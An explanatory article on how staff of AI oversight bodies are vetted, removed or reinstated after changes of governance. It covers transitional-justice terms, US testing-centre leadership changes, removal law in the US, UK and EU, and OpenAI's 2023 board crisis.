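# Vetting, removing and reinstating staff of AI oversight bodies after a change of governance

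## What vetting, removal and reinstatement mean

When new people take control of an institution, they have to decide which staff to keep, which to remove, and whether anyone who has left may return. Governments have faced these decisions after military defeats, the fall of dictatorships and ordinary elections, mostly about police officers, judges and civil servants. The decisions now also arise in AI oversight bodies, meaning the regulators, government testing centres and company safety teams that examine or restrain AI systems.

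New ministers, boards and owners face much the same practical problem everywhere. They take over a body whose staff their predecessor chose, and they do not know whether they can rely on those staff. But the staff know how the tests work, which developer is slow to grant access, and which of last year's results was less reliable than the published summary suggested, and the new leaders need that knowledge almost at once.

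A change of governance is a change in who controls an institution, and the powers new leaders gain depend on the form it takes. An election replaces the people at the top but leaves employment law in place. A new regime, after a revolution or an occupation, may rewrite that law first. A new company board leaves the legal employer unchanged, while an acquisition puts that employer under a new owner, who may have quite different plans for the safety team. A restructuring can put a unit under new control without any change at the top, as when a government moves it from one ministry to another. Some elections affect an oversight body only indirectly. The US elections of November 2026 gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress, as Wiblin recounts in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, but the president kept his office and his veto.

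### Who can compel whom

The meaning of a dismissal depends on the kind of body the new leadership has taken over, and in particular on whether its staff could force a company to change its product or the company was free to ignore them.

A regulator has statutory powers over outsiders. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), gives the example of the US road-safety agency. Its staff run cars into walls, publish the crash data and set national safety standards, and carmakers cannot opt out.

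A government testing centre tests AI models, often before release, for abilities such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It reports what it finds but does not set rules for developers. The US centre is a Commerce Department unit that began as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and is now CAISSI. It examines unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others, according to the Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). The companies take part voluntarily. In an order of June 2, 2026, the president told agencies to draw up a framework for such access. The order expressly authorises no compulsory licensing or preclearance, according to *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, from the government-technology outlet MeriTalk. The White House said in August that the framework was final, but Wang (2026) reported in *White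 House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not disclosed the document or the testing metrics.

Under the American AI Security Act, a bill now before Congress, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to their most powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk. They could generally release the models only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and if the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. A clause like that makes legal power depend on staffing, because an agency that had just lost half its reviewers would keep its legal powers but models would be released by default.

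A company safety team cannot compel anyone outside the company, and inside it has only the authority that management gives it. It can test a model, argue for a delay, and sometimes block a release if the company's rules allow it, but the people who wrote those rules can rewrite them. Outside commitments have changed this little so far. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) describes the leading companies' joint document with the White House as voluntary and a path toward self-regulation. On the whole, he welcomes it.

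Staff therefore matter differently in a body without legal powers. Its influence depends on whether developers will give it access to their models and whether outsiders believe its results, and both depend a good deal on who works there.

### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from countries emerging from war or dictatorship, where some of the people being vetted had tortured or killed. Cases at an AI office don't usually involve anything like that, so those countries' procedures are a better model than the severity of their measures.

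Vetting is an individual assessment of whether a person is fit to hold or keep a post. *Rule-of-Law Tools for Post-Conflict States* (2006), the vetting manual of the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR), defines it as "assessing integrity to determine suitability for public employment". Integrity here means whether the person's conduct has met human rights and professional standards, including in money matters. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, for example, a postwar certification programme examined what individual police officers had done between April 1992 and December 1995. The manual distinguishes integrity from capacity, the technical ability to do the job. An evaluator can be honest and still be unable to write a sound test, in which case she needs training or another post.

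Lustration is a legal rule that bars or exposes people because of their ties to a former regime or its secret police. The Czech law, the usual example, barred former secret police officers from a wide range of public offices. But people do not always lose their jobs under lustration. The reference entry *Lustration and Transitional Justice* distinguishes systems based on exclusion, exposure and confession. In Hungary, an official with a proven tie could choose between resigning and having the finding published.

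A purge is the removal of many staff for their associations or presumed loyalty, without individual findings. It is still a purge however many of those removed turn out to deserve it. *Justice as Prevention* (Mayer-Rieckh and de Greiff, 2007), a comparison of nine countries, gives denazification in Germany and de-Baathification in Iraq as the best-known cases.

Vetting has two main designs. In a review process, staff keep their posts unless the reviewers find them unfit, whereas in a reappointment process, every post becomes vacant and incumbents must apply again. Bosnia used both designs, reviewing its police officers one by one and making all its judges and prosecutors compete for their own jobs.

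Reinstatement is the return of a removed person to the same or an equivalent post, by court order, appeal or new law. For example, an evaluator who never saw the evidence against her is reinstated if a court annuls her dismissal and she goes back to her old team. A year's salary and an apology would be compensation, and a return as a junior contractor would be a new job, so neither would count as reinstatement.

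Few writers keep to these distinctions. Mayer-Rieckh and de Greiff note that respected scholars use "purge", "lustration" and "administrative justice" for the same thing. The Council of Europe's *Lustration must not turn into revenge against former collaborators* defines vetting as a way "to purge" institutions of people who lack integrity. The Federal Judicial Center's *Lustration*, a short guide from the research agency of the US courts, treats vetting as the first stage of lustration. In South Africa and Northern Ireland, "vetting" has also meant screening for risks to state security, which is closer to what an AI office does when it checks an applicant for a security clearance. So when an agency announces that it is "vetting" its staff, the word alone doesn't show whether anybody examines individual conduct or whether the person concerned can respond.

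### Three meanings of "compromised"

"Compromised" is harder to define because people use it for past misconduct, conflicts of interest and concealed loyalties. These have little in common except that people conclude from each that someone cannot be relied on in a post.

An evaluator who deleted a failed test from a report, or passed one developer's trade secrets to another, has committed misconduct. The evidence concerns past acts and comes from logs, drafts, emails and colleagues' memories. It is less clear how well such acts predict future behavior, and OHCHR treats past abuse only as an indication of possible future conduct. For all but the gravest crimes, OHCHR tells reviewers in its manual to consider the context, whether the practice was general in the institution, whether it has stopped, and whether the person has acknowledged it. The fitting response to misconduct is discipline in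 proportion to the act, from a warning to dismissal.

An official can have a conflict of interest without doing anything wrong. Under the 2003 guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a conflict arises when an official has "private-capacity interests which could improperly influence the performance of their official duties". A tester who owns shares in a company whose model she is about to test has one, even if she has never shaded a result. So may a tester who hopes to go back to that company in two years. OECD training material separates real conflicts from potential ones, which would become real if the official took on certain work, and from apparent ones, where outsiders could suspect an influence that does not exist. It classes a conflict as an integrity risk, not as corruption. The evidence is a declaration of holdings, former employers and job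 offers, checked against whatever records exist. Those records may be sparse. According to the OECD's *Conflict of interest*, only nine member countries collect data on how often people move between the public sector and outside jobs. An official with a conflict first discloses it, then usually sells the shares or accepts recusal, which means standing aside from particular decisions while keeping the post.

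A concealed loyalty, where a person secretly serves someone other than his employer, perhaps the ousted leadership, a developer or a foreign state, is worse and much harder to prove. He will not declare it, so a clean declaration proves little. Records that seem conclusive may not be. Mayer-Rieckh and de Greiff report that Czech officials working from secret police files often could not tell collaborators from victims, and that the criterion of collaboration was eventually dropped. A suspicion of concealed loyalty calls for an investigation, with limits on the person's access in the meantime, and removal if it proves true. Recusal is inadequate because it relies on the person to tell the truth about his ties.

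Confusing conflicts of interest, misconduct and concealed loyalties does damage. If leaders treat a conflict of interest as misconduct, they punish a tester for shares she openly declared, and her colleagues learn not to declare theirs. Treating a concealed loyalty as a conflict of interest fails because it relies on people to disclose what they are hiding.

Disagreement with the new policy is none of the three. Suppose an evaluator thinks the new minister is wrong to end pre-release testing, tells him so in a meeting, and then does the work she has been given. She has broken no rule, has nothing to gain privately, and has been open about her view. Severin (1996), in *Measures to dismantle the heritage of former communist totalitarian systems*, drew up guidelines for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly on the lustration of officials of one-party dictatorships. Even those officials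 were not to be subject to lustration solely "for personal opinions or beliefs". It would be odd to give an AI tester less protection for an opinion about release schedules.

There are two complications. The same document does accept the exclusion of former high officials who have shown no commitment to democratic principles and no interest in acquiring any, so conviction is not wholly off limits. But that exception concerns loyalty to the constitutional order, and a view on how to test AI models falls well short of it. The other complication is that disagreement can turn into conduct. If the evaluator refuses a lawful instruction or alters a result to embarrass the minister, the new leadership has a case against her, and the case rests on what she did. (If she reports a danger to an authority entitled to hear about it, whistleblower law may protect her.)

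A minister can still replace a chief adviser who rejects his whole programme. Some senior posts are political, and their holders expect to leave with whoever appointed them. A new leadership can fill these posts with its own people without claiming that the previous holders were compromised. It should avoid that claim, because it will follow them to their next job.

### Ways of leaving

A name missing from the staff list shows only that someone is no longer there. At least five different things may have happened.

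| Kind of departure | What happens | What it says about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | The employer ends the employment against the person's will | As much as the stated ground supports, which may be nothing |
| Forced resignation | The person signs, under threat of dismissal or exposure | Little, since nobody has tested the accusation |
| Voluntary departure | The person leaves but could have stayed | Nothing about fitness |
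| Reassignment | The person keeps a job but loses the post | Depends on whether the move is up, down or sideways |
| Dissolution of a unit | The posts disappear along with the unit | Nothing about any individual |

Removal can be hard to distinguish from voluntary departure. Under German vetting after reunification, employers often offered people facing dismissal an agreed end to the contract. Mayer-Rieckh and de Greiff note that this spared them the stigma of dismissal but took away their right to challenge the decision in court. Elsewhere in eastern Europe, people who expected exposure quit beforehand and never appeared in the official figures. Press accounts of the same departure can also differ. When a director left the US testing centre in April 2026, the Associated Press called it a firing, while MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* said variously that he had been asked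 to resign, had been removed and was resigning.

Reassignment is the most ambiguous of the five. In Greece after the junta, it could mean a transfer to an insignificant post, which was effectively a removal. It can also bring people closer to power. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report of a plan to move three senior officials of the US testing centre to the president's staff.

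OHCHR's rule for dissolution is that a person who loses a post only because the structure or the number of staff has changed should suffer no consequence in later applications. The rule also suggests a way to detect abuse. If a government closes a unit, opens a similar one and rehires everyone except the six people who had criticised it, it has purged those six, even if it officially calls the change a dissolution. Changing a general rule can have a similar effect. The Federal Judicial Center mentions lowering the retirement age for judges as an indirect form of lustration.

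### A hypothetical body of 200

Real oversight bodies differ in size and in the laws that govern them, and their personnel records are mostly closed, so the numbers here use an invented example. It is a government evaluation body with 200 staff that tests unreleased AI models for dangerous abilities, with the agreement of developers, whom it cannot compel. The US testing centre's budget of $10 million a year would provide $50,000 per person for a staff that size, before any spending on computers. The British centre is a closer match, with about eight times that budget, according to the Associated Press.

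When the new leadership arrives, the body has all 200 staff and no finding against any of them. Nobody knows whether any are compromised, in any of the three senses, or how many. Duthie (2007), in the introduction to *Justice as Prevention*, observed that vetting which looks only at individual behaviour tends to dismiss a small percentage of staff, so a leadership that expects such a review to remove half the staff will probably be disappointed.

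Suppose that a year later 160 remain. Of the 40 who left, the leadership dismissed 5 and pressed 8 into resigning. Another 12 found better-paid work, 6 moved to other government offices, and 9 lost their posts when their unit closed. A spokesman could accurately announce five dismissals, while a critic could just as accurately say that a fifth of the staff has gone. At least 13 people lost their posts against their will. The total is 22 if the closed unit is counted, and 28 if none of the six who moved wanted to go.

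## Staff removals and departures at government AI bodies

Real departures are harder to classify than hypothetical ones. The US testing centre lost its first director in February 2025. Accounts differ on whether it lost two more directors in 2026, or one director and a nominee. Its name has changed twice, and in June 2026 officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations. The published accounts focus on the directors and contain little about the evaluators who worked under them.

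### The threatened layoffs of February 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, announced in early February 2025 that she was leaving, less than three weeks after Donald Trump took office. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, quotes a post in which she praised her colleagues' skill, and mentions no pressure on her to go. On that evidence she left voluntarily, though a director appointed under one government may well expect the next to want somebody else. Laurie Locascio, director of the institute's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had left a few weeks earlier to run a standards organisation. Neither body therefore had a permanent head when the threat to the staff emerged.

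On February 19, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) put the planned number at 497, about one in seven. The cuts targeted probationary employees, who are typically in their first year in a federal post and have few protections. Most of the AI Safety Institute's staff were still on probation because the institute was so new, and Meyer thought the cuts might put an end to it.

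The institute survived, but it is much less clear how many of its own staff left. The figure of 497 is the number planned for all of NIST, not the number who left, and it probably includes staff who ran the subsidy programme for semiconductor factories. Neither Meyer nor Frazier gives a figure for the institute. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report of November 8, 2026, mentions "departures" without a number. These accounts therefore don't support the claim that the government fired 500 AI safety experts, though Frazier comes close to making it when he compares "500 AI experts" with the 205 people who earned AI doctorates in 2022.

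A layoff of everyone on probation selects people by hiring date, without individual findings. It is a purge only if the date stands in for something else, such as loyalty to the government that did the hiring. Frazier anticipates that supporters might defend the cuts by saying that removing staff who are more cautious about AI would speed up progress, which comes close to admitting that the date was a stand-in. He replies that NIST carries out policies that others in the administration set. That reply is fair for people who write technical standards but weaker for evaluators, whose judgement affects which dangers they look for and how they word the results. Frazier also concedes that cuts at the institute were less surprising than cuts elsewhere in NIST.

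### A new name in June 2025

On June 3, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presents this as a reform of the existing agency, which was to stay inside NIST. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* instead describes a new center replacing the old institute, which would make the change a dissolution. The Commerce statement does not mention vacant posts or require staff to reapply, so for them it seems to have been a change of name and instructions.

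The centre's instructions did change. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had limited innovators under the guise of national security, and promised that this would end. The department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. It also gave the centre the lead on evaluations, but only unclassified ones, a limit that became important a year later.

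### Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to direct the centre. He was out within days, and there are two accounts of what happened.

According to MeriTalk's summary of the Washington Post's account, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also attributes the removal to the White House, dates it to four days into his tenure, and reports that people attributed it partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. In this version, Burns was the director and was forced to resign or, if he refused, was dismissed.

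*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's account. The department said it had "tapped" Burns but selected Chris Fall instead while Burns was still in onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. By this account, the department withdrew an offer, or at most ended an appointment that had scarcely begun, rather than removing a sitting director. An earlier version of the article said Burns would leave CAISI, and a note at the end records the change.

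The accounts conflict on whether Burns had started work and on who made the decision. The date on his appointment papers would settle when he started, if he did. Several outlets describe him as having held the position, but some of them may be repeating the Post, so their reports are weaker evidence than they seem.

On motive there is less conflict than there seems to be. "A different direction" is not a reason, and the department could have changed direction precisely because of Anthropic. The timing fits. The company had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had declared it a supply chain risk to national security. (The National Security Agency was nevertheless using Anthropic's newest model, according to an Axios report that Mitchell cites.)

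None of these accounts alleges that Burns did anything wrong or concealed a loyalty. He may have had a conflict of interest that a minister could reasonably worry about, since he would have supervised tests of models from his former employer, Anthropic, and from its competitors while the government was in open dispute with Anthropic. But the accounts don't mention anyone asking the usual questions about a conflict: whether he still held shares, whether he had a job to return to, and whether recusal would be enough. The objection may have been simply to his association with Anthropic.

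The department was entitled to prefer another director, but it could have decided that before it chose Burns. By reversing itself within days, it left public doubt about his reliability without stating a charge he could answer.

### Chris Fall

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that Fall had earlier held posts in the White House science office and the Office of Naval Research. Fall's career had been in government, without the ties to an AI company that had apparently troubled the White House in April.

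He took over a centre whose work was growing. In early May, the government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Axios called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The same month, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the agreements. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation.

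The department confirmed on July 20 that Fall was resigning after about three months. Rozen reported for Reuters that the department gave no reason and the White House declined to comment. Reuters could not reach Fall. The limited public record indicates a voluntary departure, and nobody in these reports claims that he was pushed out. But the reports don't quote him, and in a post like his, both sides can agree to present a removal as a resignation.

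The department's description of the job changed. In April its spokesman told Mitchell that Fall would be "the next Director" and did not mention a limited term. In July, Axios' *Scoop* reported, a Commerce official said that the appointment had always been meant to be temporary and that the head of NIST had spent several weeks reviewing candidates to succeed him. Both statements could be true if the department had a private understanding with Fall. But the official gave the July account only when Fall was leaving, and it made his departure look planned. A reviewer should ask for a document from April before relying on the July account.

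Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that Fall resigned after a dispute over export controls. In June the department had imposed controls on Anthropic's new models because of their offensive cyber abilities, and it lifted them about two weeks later. Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington during the dispute, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Anthropic announced that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The department may have disliked a company citing the department's own testers, but Mitchell reports only the order of events, which is not evidence that the dispute led to Fall's resignation.

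Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on June 30, also took over as acting director of the centre. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. Nearly sixteen weeks later, when the Associated Press published its report, Raman was still running both NIST and the centre. Staff under an acting director cannot tell how long his decisions will stand.

### The halt to publication

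On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the centre to stop issuing public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeats the report, describing the halt as a pause while agencies carried out the president's June 2 executive order. Five months later the centre had still not resumed publishing them. The Associated Press dates the questions from Congress to August, but in a letter dated June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the research appear "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

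Nobody lost a post through this decision, but it affected how much influence the posts carried. The centre cannot compel developers, so much of its standing came from work that outsiders could read, such as its May evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Publication also let outsiders judge whether turnover was damaging the work. If the evaluations had become less thorough after the departures, other researchers might have noticed, but they have had nothing new to examine since June.

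The order also gave important work to other agencies. According to Budd, the president told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring advanced models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. The centre's 2025 instructions gave it the lead only on unclassified evaluations. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, and NDTV noted that the Commerce Department was taking part but the centre was not. A government can reduce a testing team's influence in this way without dismissing anyone, so a review of personnel files alone would not detect it.

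Budd addressed his letter to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, and copied it to the commerce secretary. He evidently thought the White House now made the decisions about the centre, and the reports of the following October suggest he was right.

### Closer to the White House

On October 12, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the centre, by then under its present name, CAISSI, to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters, a senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. That would mean White House management began in April, the month Burns arrived and left.

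The plan is to reassign the officials, which appears to move them closer to power. The reports did not name the three officials or say whether they had agreed. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal reporting line is not a transfer, so the two accounts may describe different stages of one plan or two separate arrangements.

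If the government lends the three officials to the White House on detail, they remain Commerce employees and keep whatever protections they have there. If they accept new appointments instead, they get the new posts' protections, which may be weaker.

There is a reasonable case for bringing the centre closer. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for it. Axios' June account of the administration partly supports this: Lutnick was imposing export controls, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was taking companies' complaints about AI safety, and Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. An evaluator's warning that has to pass through these competing officials may reach the president too late. Supporters of the move also told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps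 more money. The centre's absence from Gold Eagle gives their argument some force, since independence gains the centre little if it has no say in decisions.

Another reason is security. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a defence against external threats and foreign theft of American technology. A detailed public account of how a model broke into a network could help the next attacker, so somebody has to decide what stays secret. An elected government can reasonably make that decision.

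Critics told the Associated Press that the executive branch might politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that officials could alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. None of them gave an example of an altered result. But the halt to publication makes one hard to discover, and the staff most likely to know of one now have more to lose by speaking, which is presumably why the former officials asked for anonymity on behalf of people still in post. No statute fixes the centre's tasks or place in the government. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wants Congress to make it a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk. That would make the centre harder to move or abolish without a vote, though a president could still take an interest in its findings.

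A government can partly separate coordination from independence. It could give the head of the centre direct access to the president's advisers while leaving NIST in charge of appointments, test methods and the wording of results. The reports on the October plan describe no such division.

White House arrangements have also kept changing. On October 4, CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that a new body had been created to coordinate AI policy. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and officials named Ferguson, Michael and Kupor, and says it has no statutory authority. After the November elections, Cairncross lost his post. The Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* carries a Wall Street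 Journal report that administration officials announced Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, as his replacement. An unnamed person familiar with the change said Trump had supported firing him because he lacked the credentials for the job, which, if true, would make it a dismissal on grounds of capacity. One of the two men chosen to oversee the centre's staff had therefore gone within weeks of the plan becoming public.

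At the end of this sequence, the centre's acting director had another full-time job, its reporting lines ran partly through the White House, and it had no public output. Some testing evidently continued, since the centre still had a role in the administration's framework for examining models before deployment.

### How the US government can remove staff

Whether any of these people could have resisted removal depends on the kind of appointment they held. Two colleagues who run the same tests may have quite different rights.

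| Kind of appointment | What the government must do to remove the person | Where the person can appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Political appointee | Ask for a resignation or end the appointment; it needs no cause | Almost nowhere, apart from discrimination claims |
| Probationary employee | Give written notice, with little further procedure | The Merit Systems Protection Board, on narrow grounds such as party politics |
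| Tenured civil servant | Show misconduct, poor performance or another lawful cause, normally with 30 days' notice and a chance to reply | The Board, then a federal court |
| Career employee in Schedule Policy/Career | Follow the agency's own rules; the statutory procedure for tenured staff does not apply | Not the Board, for an ordinary dismissal |
| Member of an independent commission | Show one of the grounds in the commission's statute, if that limit is constitutional | A federal court |

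Probation explains why the threat of February 2025 was so serious for a young institute. It also explains why the same threat would be less serious two years later if the same people stayed. Since an order of April 2025, a probationary appointment ends automatically unless the agency certifies that keeping the person serves the public interest, so a manager can remove someone simply by not signing. (Courts ordered some of the probationary workers dismissed across the government in 2025 back to work, at least for a time.)

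Tenure protects a civil servant against dismissal without cause, but it does not guarantee her particular job. A government that wants an evaluator off a project therefore has easier options than dismissal. The agency can usually reassign her at the same grade and pay. It can also abolish her post in a reduction in force, a layoff in which tenure, military service, seniority and performance ratings determine who stays.

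Schedule Policy/Career removes much of this protection from career staff whose work influences policy. Trump revived the idea on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, estimated that about 50,000 posts might qualify, some 2 per cent of the workforce. The agency issued its final rule in February 2026, but the president must still order particular posts into the schedule. AIP's science policy bulletin *THE WEEK OF AUG 24, 2026* (2026) carried the headline "Federal job protections to weaken in September". Whether the change affects a particular evaluator depends on whether her own post has been moved, which her personnel papers should show.

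The president's order distinguishes between opinion and conduct. Employees in the schedule need not personally support the president or his policies, but they must carry out those policies faithfully and can be dismissed if they don't. Any fair review would draw a similar distinction between disagreement and misconduct. But these employees cannot appeal to the Board, so no outside body routinely checks whether someone dismissed for obstruction had obstructed anything.

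Suppose the invented body of 200 has 4 political appointees, 80 staff on probation and 116 with tenure. The new leadership can remove the first two groups, 84 people, quickly. If the president moves 30 of the tenured posts into Schedule Policy/Career, the number rises to 114, more than half the staff. If everyone then stays for another year and the 80 gain tenure, it falls to 34, made up of the 4 appointees and the 30 people in the moved posts. These figures measure only legal exposure to removal, not whether anyone deserves to be removed.

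### The Federal Trade Commission and *Trump v. Slaughter*

Unlike the testing centre, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has commissioners and can demand documents and bring cases. It is investigating AI companies. Congress allowed the president to remove an FTC commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

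In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the commission's two Democrats, without alleging any of those grounds. Slaughter sued, and lower courts ruled for her. In September the Supreme Court allowed her removal to stand while it considered the case, and heard argument in December. The questions in *Trump v. Slaughter* were whether the limit on removal violates the separation of powers and whether a court may order a dismissed official reinstated.

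If the limit on removal is unconstitutional, a president can dismiss a commissioner because he thinks her vote in a case against an AI company was too harsh or too lenient. If the limit stands but courts cannot reinstate officials, a dismissed commissioner may win her lawsuit and still miss the vote on the AI case. A commissioner has reasonable security in voting against the president's wishes only if the limit stands and a court can enforce it. Anyone advising on such a removal therefore has to read the judgment's ruling on remedies as well as its ruling on presidential power.

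Neither answer directly changes the status of the lawyers, economists and technologists who carry out investigations. They are mostly civil servants, and Schedule Policy/Career is the greater risk for them, especially for senior staff who advise on which cases to bring. A president with both powers could replace the commissioners and then, through the new majority, the senior staff in policy posts. Supporters would call this democratic control of an agency that can impose heavy costs on an industry. Opponents would say it gives companies under investigation good reason to lobby the White House instead of answering the commission's lawyers.

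The case may also indirectly affect tenured staff at the testing centre, because their appeals go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members have a similar statutory protection against removal. Trump dismissed a Democratic member of the Board in 2025, and for several months that year it had too few members to decide cases. If the president can remove Board members at will, tenured evaluators have less job security than the statute suggests.

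### Staff at the British and European bodies

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and its permanent staff are civil servants. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires civil servants to be selected on merit after fair and open competition, and the Civil Service Code obliges them to serve governments of any party impartially. A new minister therefore inherits the department's staff, including the institute's, except for a few political advisers who work outside the institute. From January 2027, the Employment Rights Act 2025 reduces the service required for ordinary protection against unfair dismissal from two years to six months. Under British law, refusing to renew a specialist's fixed-term contract counts as dismissal, although the employer may have a fair reason for it.

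These rules protect the staff more than the institute. The institute has no founding statute, and Meyer reports that the government changed its name and priorities in February 2025, dropping its work on bias and disinformation. An official who had specialised in those subjects might have kept her job but lost the work she had joined to do.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and has some regulatory powers over developers of general-purpose models. EU staff rules forbid officials to take instructions from any national government, so an election in France or Germany gives the winner no direct power over them. Permanent officials are very hard to dismiss, but many of the Office's technical specialists are contract agents with limited terms, and the Commission can end their contracts with notice. These agents can challenge a termination through an internal complaint and then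 in the EU's General Court. National experts on secondment remain employees of their home governments, so those governments can affect their careers when they return.

An evaluator with ten months' service in November 2026 would have had different protection against dismissal in the United States, Britain and Brussels. In the United States she would probably still have been on probation. In Britain she could have challenged a dismissal for whistleblowing or discrimination, but generally not an ordinary unfair dismissal. As a contract agent in Brussels she would normally have completed her nine-month probation, and to dismiss her the Commission would have had to give reasons that a court could examine.

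## Safety staff at AI companies after changes of control

Company safety staff usually have less protection than the government evaluators who test the same models. Companies don't publish personnel records, so most of what outsiders know about a departure comes from leaked memos, posts by former staff and, occasionally, court testimony.

OpenAI has the fullest public record. Control of its board changed in November 2023, and a restructuring in October 2025 changed how its parent charity governs the business. Over the same period, the company closed several safety teams. The company dismissed very few people, and some of those who left had campaigned for the chief executive, who remained in charge, though some critics see a slow purge.

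| When | What happened to people | Link to the change of board in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The board dismissed Sam Altman; he returned within days and three directors lost their seats | Direct |
| April 2024 | OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner | Disputed |
| May 2024 | Both leaders of Superalignment resigned; OpenAI moved remaining staff to other teams | Strong for one leader, plausible for others |
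| October 2024 | The head of AGI Readiness resigned; OpenAI reassigned his team | Weak |
| February 2026 | OpenAI reassigned the Mission Alignment team | Weak |
| Summer 2026 | The head of safety systems left; safety teams moved under research | None shown |
| July 2026 | OpenAI reassigned the work of Preparedness, but denies disbanding it | None shown |

### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI began as a charity, and the charity's board governs the company. In November 2023 the board had six members. Sam Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and chairman, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were independent directors.

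On November 17, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman. In a statement that OpenAI (2023) published that day, they said a "deliberative review process" had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They removed Brockman as chairman but wanted him to keep his job. He quit in protest, as Fortune (2023) reported.

More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return, according to Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter on the AI industry. On November 21 the company agreed to rehire him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman thanked Toner and McCauley for helping to reach the settlement and wrote that "we didn't lose a single employee".

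He was not counting the directors. Toner and McCauley agreed to go, but nearly the whole staff was against them, so their resignations were closer to forced than voluntary. Sutskever lost his board seat but kept his job at that point.

The first people to lose their posts were the directors who oversaw OpenAI. They had the legal power to remove Altman as chief executive, and three of the four who used it were off the board within two weeks. A safety researcher without that power might well have concluded that challenging him was risky.

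### A review after the decision

On December 8 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine what had happened. Taylor and Summers oversaw the work. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024.

WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and had described its reasons accurately, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted hurriedly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. They did have evidence, which Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had spent months collecting (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). But the directors still should have put this privately collected evidence to Altman before removing him.

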